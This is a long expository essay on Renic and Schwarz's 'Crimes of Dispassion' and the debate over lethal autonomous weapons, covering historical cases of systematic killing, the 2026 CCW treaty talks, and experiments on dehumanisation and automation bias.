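# Renic and Schwarz's "Crimes of Dispassion": autonomous weapons and systematic killing

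## The article and the debate over autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have argued since the 2000s over whether armed forces should have such weapons. One argument in favour is that machines might make war more humane because they lack emotions such as the rage, fear and hatred that drive soldiers to commit atrocities. Renic and Schwarz (2023) reject this argument in *Crimes of Dispassion*. They reply that cold and orderly killing has its own record of atrocity, and that autonomous weapons likewise deprive the people under attack of moral standing and their attackers of moral agency.

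When the article came out, Neil Renic worked at the Centre for Military Studies of the University of Copenhagen and Elke Schwarz at Queen Mary University of London. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics that has pressed for treaty limits on autonomous weapons since 2009. Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow, two of the critics whose work they build on, helped found it, so Renic and Schwarz write as participants in the dispute. Cambridge University Press published the article online on 1 December 2023. It appeared in *Ethics & International Affairs*, the journal of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs (volume 37, issue 3, pages 321–343).

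### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States and scholars define autonomous weapons in different ways, and this disagreement has slowed attempts to regulate them. Renic and Schwarz use the definition that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) put to a UN expert meeting in April 2016: "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions". The critical functions are selecting a target and attacking it. Selecting includes searching for, identifying and tracking the target, and attacking means using force to neutralise, damage or destroy it. A weapon that does both without human intervention is autonomous. Renic and Schwarz mostly call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS.

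Writers on the subject also sort weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person has decided on that particular attack, as with a remotely piloted drone. With a human on the loop, the weapon picks and strikes targets by itself while a person supervises and may be able to stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon starts and completes the attack unsupervised. Renic and Schwarz count the last two kinds as autonomous. Their definition excludes software that only recommends targets while a person formally makes the decision, although they extend some of their worries to "AI-infused killing more broadly".

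Renic and Schwarz's examples are loitering munitions (explosive drones that wait over an area until a target appears) and armed drone swarms, both with onboard AI. Such a system compares its sensor data with patterns learned from training data, identifies a possible target, and attacks once the match passes a set threshold. The training data have to suit the particular conflict, and engineers have to update them often, because even slightly unfamiliar data can cause errors.

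Autonomous weapons appeal to militaries mostly because of their speed. Autonomy can cut the time between detecting a target and firing on it from minutes to seconds. In 2021, General John Murray of the US Army asked an audience at a military academy whether a human could choose which robots in a swarm to engage and then make 100 individual decisions, and whether a human needed to be in the loop at all. The Pentagon has similar reasons for planning Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a single network joining the sensors and weapons of every US service. Some defence officials expect that commanders who now take days to analyse a situation may have hours, minutes or even seconds.

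### Critics and defenders

By 2023 the critics had three main objections. Sharkey, a computer scientist, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, argued that the weapons lack the technical capacity to comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Two of its duties are particularly hard for them to meet. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. Sparrow, a philosopher, pointed to a responsibility gap. If the system makes a lethal choice that nobody expected or that breaks the law, there may be no one whom a court or commander can fairly hold to account.

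Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer, objected on grounds of dignity. He argued that people facing an autonomous weapon have no way "of appealing to the humanity of the enemy", because they face a machine. Better engineering could in principle resolve Sharkey's and Suchman's objections, but not Heyns's, which applies equally to a machine that never hits the wrong person.

The defenders' best-known argument comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who held that engineers can build unmanned systems without the emotions, such as anger and frustration, that cloud soldiers' judgement in battle. Steven Umbrello and colleagues likewise looked forward to machines capable of "unwavering, precise combat". In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the government, said that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with humanitarian law "if properly designed,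 tested, and used". The hope has some basis, since human misidentification accounted for close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to a 2018 study by Larry Lewis that Renic and Schwarz themselves cite. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues argued that the machines would also benefit soldiers by relieving them of the burden of killing and so of the risk of moral injury, the lasting damage that taking part in killing can do to a person's conscience.

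Deane Baker defended autonomous weapons on other grounds. He argued that they are tools that reflect the intent of whoever decides to use them, so the decision to kill never passes to the machine, and that their use can in principle comply with both the ethics and the laws of war. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, later Renic and Schwarz's main critic, made a similar point. If Baker and Heller are right, Sparrow's responsibility gap closes, since a human has made the decision and can answer for it.

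Renic and Schwarz call these observations "true but incomplete". Nobody writes out all of an AI targeting system's rules beforehand. Engineers train it on data, and it makes many calculations that no person supervises. It improves through error, which in war means that people die while it improves. After each update, the engineers must ask again whether they have tested the system adequately. Renic and Schwarz side with the lawyer Thompson Chengeta, who argued that people who design a machine to make every critical decision without human control have delegated the legal and ethical judgement to it. Baker could reply that the choice to delegate is a human choice too. The dispute is then about how much that choice covers, and whether somebody who launches a weapon has decided on the particular deaths that follow.

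### Cold violence

Defenders of autonomous weapons often complain that their opponents compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who is reflective, rational and compassionate, when actual soldiers are frequently confused, distressed and volatile. Renic and Schwarz largely accept this complaint. They agree that combatants have murdered and terrorised innocent people throughout the history of war, often out of passion. But they object that the defenders count only these crimes of passion and leave out killings that people planned, organised and carried out with little personal animosity, sometimes in the spirit of pest control. They call such killings "cold violence", a term from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who wrote that it ought to trouble us far more than "the beast of rage in man".

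This changes what defenders of autonomous weapons have to show. A machine's lack of hatred is a reason to expect fewer massacres driven by emotion, but not fewer dispassionate ones, which Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons are more likely to accelerate than to prevent. They add that humans remain involved, and they fear that armed forces, in escaping the volatile misconduct of individuals, will sink further into "the cold, dispassionate misconduct of human systems".

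Renic and Schwarz open "Crimes of Dispassion" with a letter that the German philosopher Günther Anders wrote in June 1959 to Claude Eatherly, a former US Air Force pilot who was by then a psychiatric patient. Eatherly had played a fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima, flying the aircraft that checked the weather, but felt immense guilt over it. Anders feared what the letter called the "technification" of our being, in which people become working parts of a technical system. "Like screws in a machine", people could now contribute, indirectly and unknowingly, to actions whose effects they could not see or picture, and which they would have condemned had they been able to picture them. Renic and Schwarz set beside this a warning from Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics, who, like Anders, did not assume that anyone involved was angry. Wiener wrote in 1950 that an organisation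 which uses human beings as "cogs and levers and rods" has made them parts of a machine, even though they are flesh and blood.

### The argument in outline

Renic and Schwarz object to what they call intensified systematisation: violence in which calculation, classification and optimisation for killing become paramount. They do not object to system as such. Armies have always organised themselves, and the laws of war are fixed rules that hold whatever a particular soldier feels.

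1. Killing with autonomous weapons is always intensely systematic. Commander, operator and target all become elements of one technical process.
2. Intensely systematic killing degrades its targets. It sorts people into fixed categories and suppresses the individual differences that might show that a particular person is not a legitimate target.
3. Intensely systematic killing degrades the agents who carry it out. Judgement, personal responsibility and self-reflection have little room to operate.
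4. Both kinds of degradation weaken important restraints on the use of force in war.

Therefore autonomous weapons endanger those restraints, and anyone hoping to make war more humane should, in the authors' words, "look elsewhere".

To support the premise that systematic killing degrades both targets and agents, Renic and Schwarz draw on historical cases, from colonial warfare and the Nazi camps to Vietnam and the US drone programme, and on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of how moral restraint gives way. To argue that autonomous weapons belong with these cases, they rely on how AI systems classify the things they detect. They are comparing processes of killing, and they caution more than once against reading the comparison as a claim of moral equivalence with genocide. They place systematic violence on a spectrum from the routine and unproblematic to the genocidal, and they describe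 the violence of autonomous weapons as "not morally close" to the mass killing of the twentieth century. They also end with a milder claim than some they make earlier, that autonomous violence contains conditions that "might facilitate moral infraction".

### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts worked under a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's nature (quoted in CCW, 2025). The group's provisional draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as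 a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Renic and Schwarz discuss roughly the same weapons.

Pressure for a treaty grew before the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly had called on the parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described the weapons as already a reality and the conference as a chance to start negotiating a new protocol. In August the ICRC judged the experts' draft a sufficient basis for a binding instrument, and on 4 September the experts adopted their final report by consensus (United Nations transcript, 2026). On the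 conference's first day, Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'*, 2026).

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 supporting countries midway through the week (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

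The majority did not get the negotiations it wanted. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate". The most detailed account of the last night comes from Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International, who opposed the outcome. He writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that at about two in the morning the text on the screen still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the proposal to negotiate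 and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both had been removed by half past three.

The remaining mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force the parties have yet to settle. This goes somewhat further than the experts' previous task of formulating elements. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed it as a mandate to begin drafting, in a release reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. But Schwarz, quoted by Løvold, called it a "damp squib outcome that threatens human control and human life". Any binding protocol would still need the consent of Russia and the United States, and some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a new process outside the convention.

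## Systematic killing and the people targeted

Renic and Schwarz define intensified systematisation as beginning when calculation and classification become "paramount", which distinguishes it from ordinary military organisation. A quartermaster, for example, counts shells so that a battery can carry out its orders. In the cases that worry Renic and Schwarz, calculation and classification largely determine who is killed, and facts about a person that fit no category are left out of the decision.

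The laws of war also classify people. Renic and Schwarz value the rules on distinction, prisoners and perfidy (feigning a protected status, such as surrender, in order to attack) because combatants' own judgement has so often failed. But these rules restrict killing and depend on what individuals do. A soldier who surrenders, for example, immediately stops being a lawful target. The boundary between this kind of classification and systematic killing is not entirely sharp, since Renic and Schwarz offer no test for when organisation becomes intensified, and Heller argues that the law of war relies on simple categories too.

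### Three historical cases

Target degradation, the harm to the moral standing of the people under attack, begins when someone in authority defines an enemy by a few visible or recorded traits. People who fit this definition can rarely contest it and may not know it exists.

Renic and Schwarz begin with the Second Boer War of 1899–1902. Under Herbert Kitchener, the British commander in chief, troops hunted Boer guerrillas in drives "organised like a sporting shoot" and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. They also cleared the country of everything that might sustain the guerrillas, including women and children. Renic and Schwarz attribute this description to Kitchener but take it from Thomas Pakenham's 1979 history of the war. The words are probably Pakenham's own, since the passage describes the war's "last phase" in retrospect. British forces put the civilians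 in camps without giving them a chance to show that they hadn't helped the guerrillas, and tens of thousands died there, mostly of disease.

In the Nazi camps, each prisoner wore a strip of cloth with a triangle whose colour showed the wearer's category: political prisoner, Jehovah's Witness, homosexual, criminal, Jew and so on. Renic and Schwarz quote the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who wrote that under the SS bestiality gave way to "an absolutely cold and systematic destruction of human bodies".

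Their last case in this group is Vietnam. Robert McNamara, who had come to the Pentagon from the Ford Motor Company, believed that with enough data war could become rational and controllable. The statistic that mattered most was the number of enemy dead, so units came under pressure to kill as many suspected enemies as they could. Nick Turse, whose history of the war Renic and Schwarz use, writes that anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes was a potential adversary. An American medic, Wayne Smith, called the body count "a real incentivizing of death". Estimates of violent deaths, including both soldiers and civilians, run from 1.1 million to 3.8 million, and nobody ever fully counted the civilians.

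Camp officials sorted people into categories to carry out a policy the regime had already chosen. In Vietnam, by contrast, the US Army rewarded high body counts, and the category of "enemy" widened to increase them.

The US military continued to manage wars by numbers after McNamara. In Vietnam it had not only counted bodies but also used the Hamlet Evaluation System to score villages for enemy presence and government control, often from subjective or manipulated reports. Collateral damage estimates at first dealt with infrastructure and later came to predict civilian deaths. In the wars after 2001, the military used "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", which set how many civilian deaths a commander could accept in a planned strike without higher approval. Decision-support software now searches drone footage, satellite images and intercepted signals for possible targets.

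This institutional continuity gives the comparison with AI some support, but the cut-off values also complicate it. Critics fear that a fixed number comes to be treated as an acceptable number of deaths. Yet commanders sometimes worked under a limit of zero, and then needed senior permission for any strike likely to kill a civilian. So the same kind of arithmetic that drove killing in Vietnam could also restrain killing. The Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018.

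### How far the comparison holds

Renic and Schwarz claim that these episodes share a process with autonomous weapons but are not morally equivalent to them. In this process, an organisation classifies people by certain characteristics, uses violence instrumentally and often without passion, and spreads responsibility among many people. They treat the camps as the extreme case, where these features are easiest to see, and say the same features occur elsewhere "to far less severe degrees".

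Even this limited claim has a selection problem, because all three cases are remembered as warnings precisely because they ended in mass death. Testing whether systematic methods make atrocity more likely would also require looking at systematic campaigns that did not end that way. Renic and Schwarz say that such violence exists, at the "routine and unproblematic" end of their spectrum, but they do not examine an example. Britain's air defence in 1940 would be one. Radar stations and observers reported to a central filter room, controllers plotted the raids, and fighters flew where the controllers sent them. This was a highly systematic way of killing German aircrew, yet hardly anyone considers it an atrocity. The aircrew were classified accurately as attackers, since a bomber over Kent was on a bombing raid whatever its crew were like as individuals. This suggests that classification is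 dangerous mainly when it relies on traits, such as a conical hat, that have little to do with whether a person may be attacked.

Murderous policy may also explain more of the killing than method does. The Nazi state had decided to destroy the Jews of Europe, and its card files and triangle badges served that decision. A government can use similar records to hand out rations. The Boer drives also followed from a decision to clear the country of its people. Vietnam is better evidence for Renic and Schwarz, because the United States had no policy of exterminating the Vietnamese, but its way of measuring success made the killing worse than its policy required. Vietnam is also the closest of these cases to what a modern army is likely to do with autonomous weapons.

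The Holocaust raises a further difficulty. Renic and Schwarz write that Nazi Germany used new technologies to kill at a distance and so avoid what the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called the "horrors of face-to-face-killing". But German units and their local helpers shot more than a million Jews at close range, many of them beside pits near their own homes. The killers could see each victim and still carried out the murders. Renic and Schwarz could answer that the shootings were also organised, with orders, units and tallies, and that systematic killing can be dispassionate even at close range. That answer is fair, but it weakens the idea that physical distance strips victims of their standing, which is one reason to expect machines to be worse than men with rifles.

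### How a classifier makes a person an object

Renic and Schwarz connect this history with AI through how image recognition works. A computer represents an image as numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. Engineers train a network on many images that people have labelled, for example as "enemy". Training adjusts the network to reduce an error function, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. In the process, the network learns to pick out features that help separate the labelled classes. Given a new image, it returns a category and a degree of confidence, such as 92%. The system may combine this result with data on behaviour and context to classify somebody as fitting or departing from a pattern of normal life.

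The system's output is an estimate about a class of people with similar data, so it may mark someone for attack for reasons that have little to do with who that person is or what they intend. Renic and Schwarz quote the media scholar John Cheney-Lippold, who writes that such people "cannot rely on anything unique to them", since others have decided which reference class they belong to.

The word "object" is ambiguous here. In computer vision, an object is anything the software can detect and label. A car with automatic braking also treats a pedestrian as an object in this sense, and it does so to avoid hitting them. If reducing a person to data is degrading, it becomes so when someone accepts the label as a sufficient reason to kill.

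An invented example shows how much can go wrong before that question arises. Suppose that a town has 10,000 people, 100 of them combatants, and that a classifier correctly identifies 95% of the combatants and 95% of the civilians. It flags 95 combatants, but also 495 of the 9,900 civilians. If nearly all of the 10,000 people were soldiers, nearly all of those flagged would be soldiers too.

| | 100 combatants in 10,000 | 9,000 combatants in 10,000 |
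|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged | 95 | 8,550 |
| Civilians flagged | 495 | 50 |
| Civilians as a share of those flagged | 84% | 0.6% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns, but most of the people it flags in the town are civilians. Civilians there are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more false identifications than correct ones. To bring civilians down to 5% of those flagged in the town, while still finding 95 combatants, it would have to classify 99.95% of civilians correctly. This supports Renic and Schwarz's particular worry about counterterrorism and urban warfare. It also helps to explain why Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, expected autonomous weapons to do much better against tanks, warships and aircraft in a confined area, where they might even distinguish targets more reliably than people do.

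Real weapons can fail in cruder ways. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. They were the first civilian deaths that Ukraine had documented from a drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The New York Times*. According to Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026), the drones had been trained to attack fuel canisters, and one miscalculated its flight path and exploded near people running for shelter. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. The deaths support an objection to autonomous weapons based on error, but they are weaker evidence of target degradation, because on this account neither a person nor a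 machine had classified the victims as enemies.

### The dispute over dignity

If the classifier in the invented town flagged all 100 combatants and no one else, the objection about error would no longer apply, but Heyns's objection from dignity still would. Renic and Schwarz accept that an autonomous weapon and a remotely piloted drone with the same missile leave the same burnt and torn bodies. They locate the wrong in the targeting process, writing that people "deserve to remain free of predation from systems that lack the capacity" to weigh their moral worth.

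Renic and Schwarz object partly that the weapon cannot recognise everything that bears on whether a person is morally liable to attack, a gap that better engineering might narrow. They also object that it has no conception of the target as a subject, which greater accuracy would not change. Haiden (2025) quotes their passage in *Non-conscious on conscious violence* and infers that such critics are really troubled by the machine's lack of consciousness. They would still object to a sophisticated weapon even though it might do more to preserve life than an exhausted soldier would. Haiden argues that the best-known arguments do not show why killing by something non-conscious must violate dignity.

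Artillery shells also kill without any assessment of a person's worth. Paul Scharre, who has written a history of autonomous weapons, called the appeal to dignity "an unusual, almost bizarre critique" and pointed out that no tradition of war grants enemies a dignified death. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College quotes this remark in The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* and replies that it misses the point, because the complaint is about what people owe one another when they decide to kill. A person can look for reasons not to shoot, including ones nobody listed beforehand, and so can show mercy.

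Sparrow had already tried to base this complaint on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we do to people intentionally, even in war, we must aim at them as subjects. Sparrow argued that this relationship is missing when an autonomous weapon decides to attack, and that in a sense nobody decides whether the target should die. But Sparrow recognised that existing weapons raise a similar problem. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who will die, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If those weapons allow respect between killer and killed, an autonomous weapon may too, provided that we regard it as a tool of the commander who launches it.

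So Sparrow appealed instead to convention. Desecrating a corpse is wrong, even though what counts as desecration depends partly on shared understandings. Sparrow thought most people already feel that sending a robot to kill human beings treats them "like vermin". On this view it does not matter that a robot and a helicopter may fire identical missiles, because the commander has chosen the robot as the means of killing. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a reply also called *Robots and Respect*, answered that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is "illusory". They added that if sending soldiers would be permissible, and sending machines would kill fewer civilians, then sending the machines is compatible with respect.

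Renic and Schwarz do not discuss the cruise missile directly, but their article contains an answer. They defend standards that they admit human-centred systems constantly fail to meet, but they say autonomous weapons "lack the very capacity to meet these standards". Even a gunner who fails to think about the people under the shells could have done so.

The capacity for moral judgement distinguishes a person from a machine, but it is less useful for distinguishing between uses of weapons. A gunner who shells a grid square has this capacity, yet it does nothing for people the gunner never sees. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has it too, and chooses the area, the hour and the kind of target. Uses of weapons differ in how closely a human judgement fits the particular people who die. The fit is poor when a weapon searches a city for suspicious individuals over several days, and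 much closer when it hunts warships in a stretch of sea for an hour. The dignity claim is therefore strongest against weapons that pick out individual people, but in that form it also counts against mines and some kinds of bombardment. Renic and Schwarz could accept that result, though their objection would then no longer be specific to autonomous weapons.

Pfaff ultimately defends autonomous weapons using a principle from the political theorist Arthur Applbaum that we can follow a rule for a person's sake if it sometimes benefits them and never disadvantages them. If autonomous weapons are more precise and never kill in rage or fatigue, using them could express respect for the people at risk. The requirement that a person never be disadvantaged is demanding, because a weapon that lowers total deaths may still raise the danger for someone it misidentifies because of their appearance.

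### Dehumanisation and support for violence

Target degradation also implies a psychological claim, that people more readily accept the deaths of victims they see as less than human. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) tested this in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* by asking 101 people about drone strikes. When the questions focused on civilian deaths in Iraq, participants who credited Iraqi civilians with less capacity for thought and feeling approved of the strikes more (the correlation between perceived humanity and approval was −0.34). When the questions focused on killing terrorists, perceived humanity made no significant difference to approval.

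In another experiment, 363 people imagined breaking a stranger's thumb for $2 million. They were more willing when the description said only that he was a man than when it gave his name, looks and temperament. When they instead imagined doing it to punish him for recruiting young women into prostitution, the description did not matter, although the contrast between the two situations fell just short of statistical significance. Rai and colleagues also found that merely imagining harming a stranger for money led people to rate him as less human. Cold violence is instrumental in the same way, so these results fit Renic and Schwarz's account fairly well where civilians die as a by-product, but less well where the attackers think the enemy deserves to die.

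Some psychologists suspect that calling people subhuman is only a way of expressing hatred. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* by pooling earlier studies with 128,022 participants, surveying people in four conflicts and running an experiment in the United States. Dehumanisation predicted support for violence even after accounting for dislike. In the experiment, material showing enemy soldiers' remorse and moral agency reduced support for war crimes, apparently in large part because participants came to see the soldiers as more human. But most of this research concerns people who liken an enemy to animals, whereas Renic and Schwarz fear that autonomous weapons will reduce people to data. A little evidence suggests that the effect does not depend on strong emotion. In the experiment reported in *Human or not?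 Political rhetoric and foreign policy attitudes*, dehumanising language made people more hawkish without making them more disgusted or angry.

According to Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, nobody had tested whether autonomous weapons themselves have this effect. Lushenko and co-authors had earlier varied the skin colour, location, sex and gender role of people targeted in imaginary US drone strikes. None of these details raised support for the strikes, which was highest among respondents who learned least about the target. That resembles the result with the anonymous stranger, and suggests that withholding facts about a person makes the person easier to kill.

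In November 2025, Lushenko announced a new experiment that presents targets as animals or objects, in words or pictures, and varies whether an operator or a machine makes the decision. The team surveyed representative samples of Americans and Israelis, and Lushenko expected pictures that present people as objects to have the stronger effect. An abstract for a June 2026 conference, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies* (2026), describes what appears to be the American part of the study but gives no results, and none seem to have come out since.

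For a related experiment reported in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion in much the same way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more favourable overall. These results are a problem for Sparrow's appeal to a shared revulsion, since attitudes that differ between countries and shift with information about error look less like a settled convention about respect. All these studies measure what the public approves of in a survey, which may differ from what soldiers and commanders do with the weapons.

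## Systematic killing and the people who kill

Renic and Schwarz claim that systematic killing also weakens the judgement and sense of responsibility of the people who carry it out, an effect they call agent degradation. They take their explanation from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who began studying such violence after US soldiers massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. In 1973, Kelman accepted that hostility towards the victims, often racial, plays a large part in mass killing. But he doubted it was the main cause, and asked what weakens the inhibitions that usually stop people from killing.

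Kelman argued that authorisation, routinisation and dehumanisation weaken moral restraints against violence. Authorisation occurs when a legitimate authority orders, encourages or quietly tolerates violence, often for a goal that seems to outrank ordinary morality. Subordinates then take part without feeling that they have decided anything, and may set aside any objections they have. Routinisation turns the violence into a job with fixed steps. Subordinates have fewer decisions to make and focus on the details of the task rather than its meaning, so they may never think of an objection. Dehumanisation puts the victims outside the community to which moral rules apply, so those who kill them may find nothing to object to.

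Kelman thought that these processes dehumanise perpetrators too. People who obey without question and kill routinely no longer choose according to their own values, and each becomes, in Kelman's phrase, "alienated within his task". This does not excuse them. Kelman (2005), in *The policy context of torture*, held torturers responsible for the harm they do and their superiors responsible for the policies behind it. Torturers work close to their victims, so the three processes evidently need neither distance nor advanced technology. Since all three can occur in armies without autonomous weapons, Renic and Schwarz have to show that the weapons make these processes worse.

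### The American drone programme

Their most recent historical example is the US drone programme, in which people flew the aircraft remotely and made the decision to strike. Officials justified the strikes as attacks on confirmed, high-level terrorists. The journalist Ryan Devereaux, working from leaked documents, wrote that the United States had spent tremendous resources on killing "a never-ending stream of nobodies". Renic and Schwarz conclude that standards fell as the killing became routine. But their source for the original standard is a remark that John Kerry, then secretary of state, made in May 2013, more than a decade after the first strikes. The example is therefore better evidence of a gap between what officials said and what the programme did than of a decline over time.

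Barack Obama's testimony supports the claim of decline more directly. In a 2020 interview, he said that the machinery of the programme "started becoming too easy", and that he had to impose reforms to remind everyone involved that "this isn't target practice". His account describes routinisation quite exactly, and it also shows that the authority that had approved the killing was able to restrain it.

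As evidence of dehumanisation, Renic and Schwarz quote an American intelligence source on how the special operations community viewed the people it hunted. To an analyst, such a person was just a "selector", an identifier, such as a phone number, that agencies use to track someone. Analysts eventually stopped using the person's name, before anyone had asked whether the killing would be legitimate. In a footnote, however, Renic and Schwarz say that this dehumanisation worked mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts of drone strikes describe intimacy and psychological strain. The programme is therefore better evidence about the organisation than about the crews who fired the missiles.

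### Authority from the machine

In Kelman's cases, authority comes down a chain of command. Renic and Schwarz argue that with autonomous weapons it also comes from the machine, which seems neutral and better at calculating than any person. Commanders and operators rarely understand how the system reached its result, so they have little basis for challenging it, whatever their rank. Psychologists call the resulting tendency to accept a machine's output automation bias, and short deadlines make it worse. Renic and Schwarz cite Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, whose research on air defence systems suggests that operators with only seconds to act may know too little to question a target or abort an attack.

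*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people defer to a machine. First 135 students and then 423 people online played drone operators. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told them it could make mistakes. In fact, its advice was random, and it disagreed with them half the time.

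When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification in 58% of cases and the online participants in 67%. Across all the disagreements, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% among the students and from 65% to 41% online. The online result is worse than guessing because participants' first answers were usually right, so a robot that contradicted them was usually wrong. When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so the loss over the whole task was about half as large.

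The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box changed people's minds almost as often as a talking humanoid. Participants showed some restraint, since they were less willing to change their answer after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. However, they were not soldiers, and their task was to remember symbols, which Holbrook and colleagues admit bears no resemblance to military threat detection. They also received no feedback during the task on how often they or the robot had been right.

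This experiment bears on authorisation, but it does not fit Kelman's account neatly. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to defer to it, and Holbrook and colleagues infer that people were at least partly trusting its competence, not simply obeying it. Unlike Kelman's subordinates, who stop asking whether an act is right, these participants may have kept asking but relied on bad information about who was in the picture.

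Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, found no sign that advice carries more authority when it comes from a machine. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser, which was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. After they made a first choice, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did ten of the 21 with a human one. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The sample is small, and no group reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

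### Divided tasks and missing decisions

Routinisation affects the organisation as well as the individual. Some people design an autonomous weapon, others write its algorithms or set limits on its actions, and an operator may watch a screen. Each can do the work well without considering whether a particular person should die. Renic and Schwarz value doubt about a target because it makes someone stop and think, and that person may notice that the rules have wrongly included somebody. They cite John Emery, who calls such pauses "meaningful inefficiencies", and a process designed for speed tends to remove them.

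Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied what happens when software leaves a supervisor almost nothing to decide. Their 274 participants supervised an autonomous delivery drone through ten emergencies and had up to seven seconds to respond to each. The screen always listed six actions, but depending on the group, participants could choose from all six, four, two or only one. They could also reject them all. In the final emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants who had only one option felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they had known less and had less influence on the outcome. Those with two, four or six options did not differ significantly.

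Kelman's routinisation reduces the need to decide in much the same way. The results also suggest that people can still feel responsible when their options are greatly narrowed, as long as they have some real choice. But the comparison with targeting is imperfect, because a veto over an attack is a more meaningful choice than the one these participants had. They seldom rejected the only available action, and doing so could not save the drone, whereas an operator who rejects a proposed target may save a life.

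In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) tested 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy in a pilot study that was closer to combat. The cadets watched a simulated radar screen and decided whether to attack an enemy. In the difficult trials, holding fire meant that five allies died, while attacking risked killing ten, twenty or thirty allies nearby. The cadets worked with three levels of help and rated their responsibility after each, on a scale from −100 to 100.

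| Help from the system | Felt responsibility | Choices with the lowest expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| Marker showing the area at risk | 84 | 94.1% |
| Marker and a scale of expected losses | 72 | 92.6% |
| Marker and a recommendation | 59 | 95.8% |

Cadets felt less responsible with either kind of extra help than with the marker alone. The difference between the scale and the recommendation was not statistically significant. Neither the share of attacks nor an indirect measure of agency changed significantly. The agency measure relies on people perceiving less time between an action and its effect when they have acted voluntarily.

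*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports a later experiment by the same group, in which cadets received support from either an aggressive or a conservative system. The system's advice influenced their decisions in the difficult trials, and they reported feeling less responsible when working with either system.

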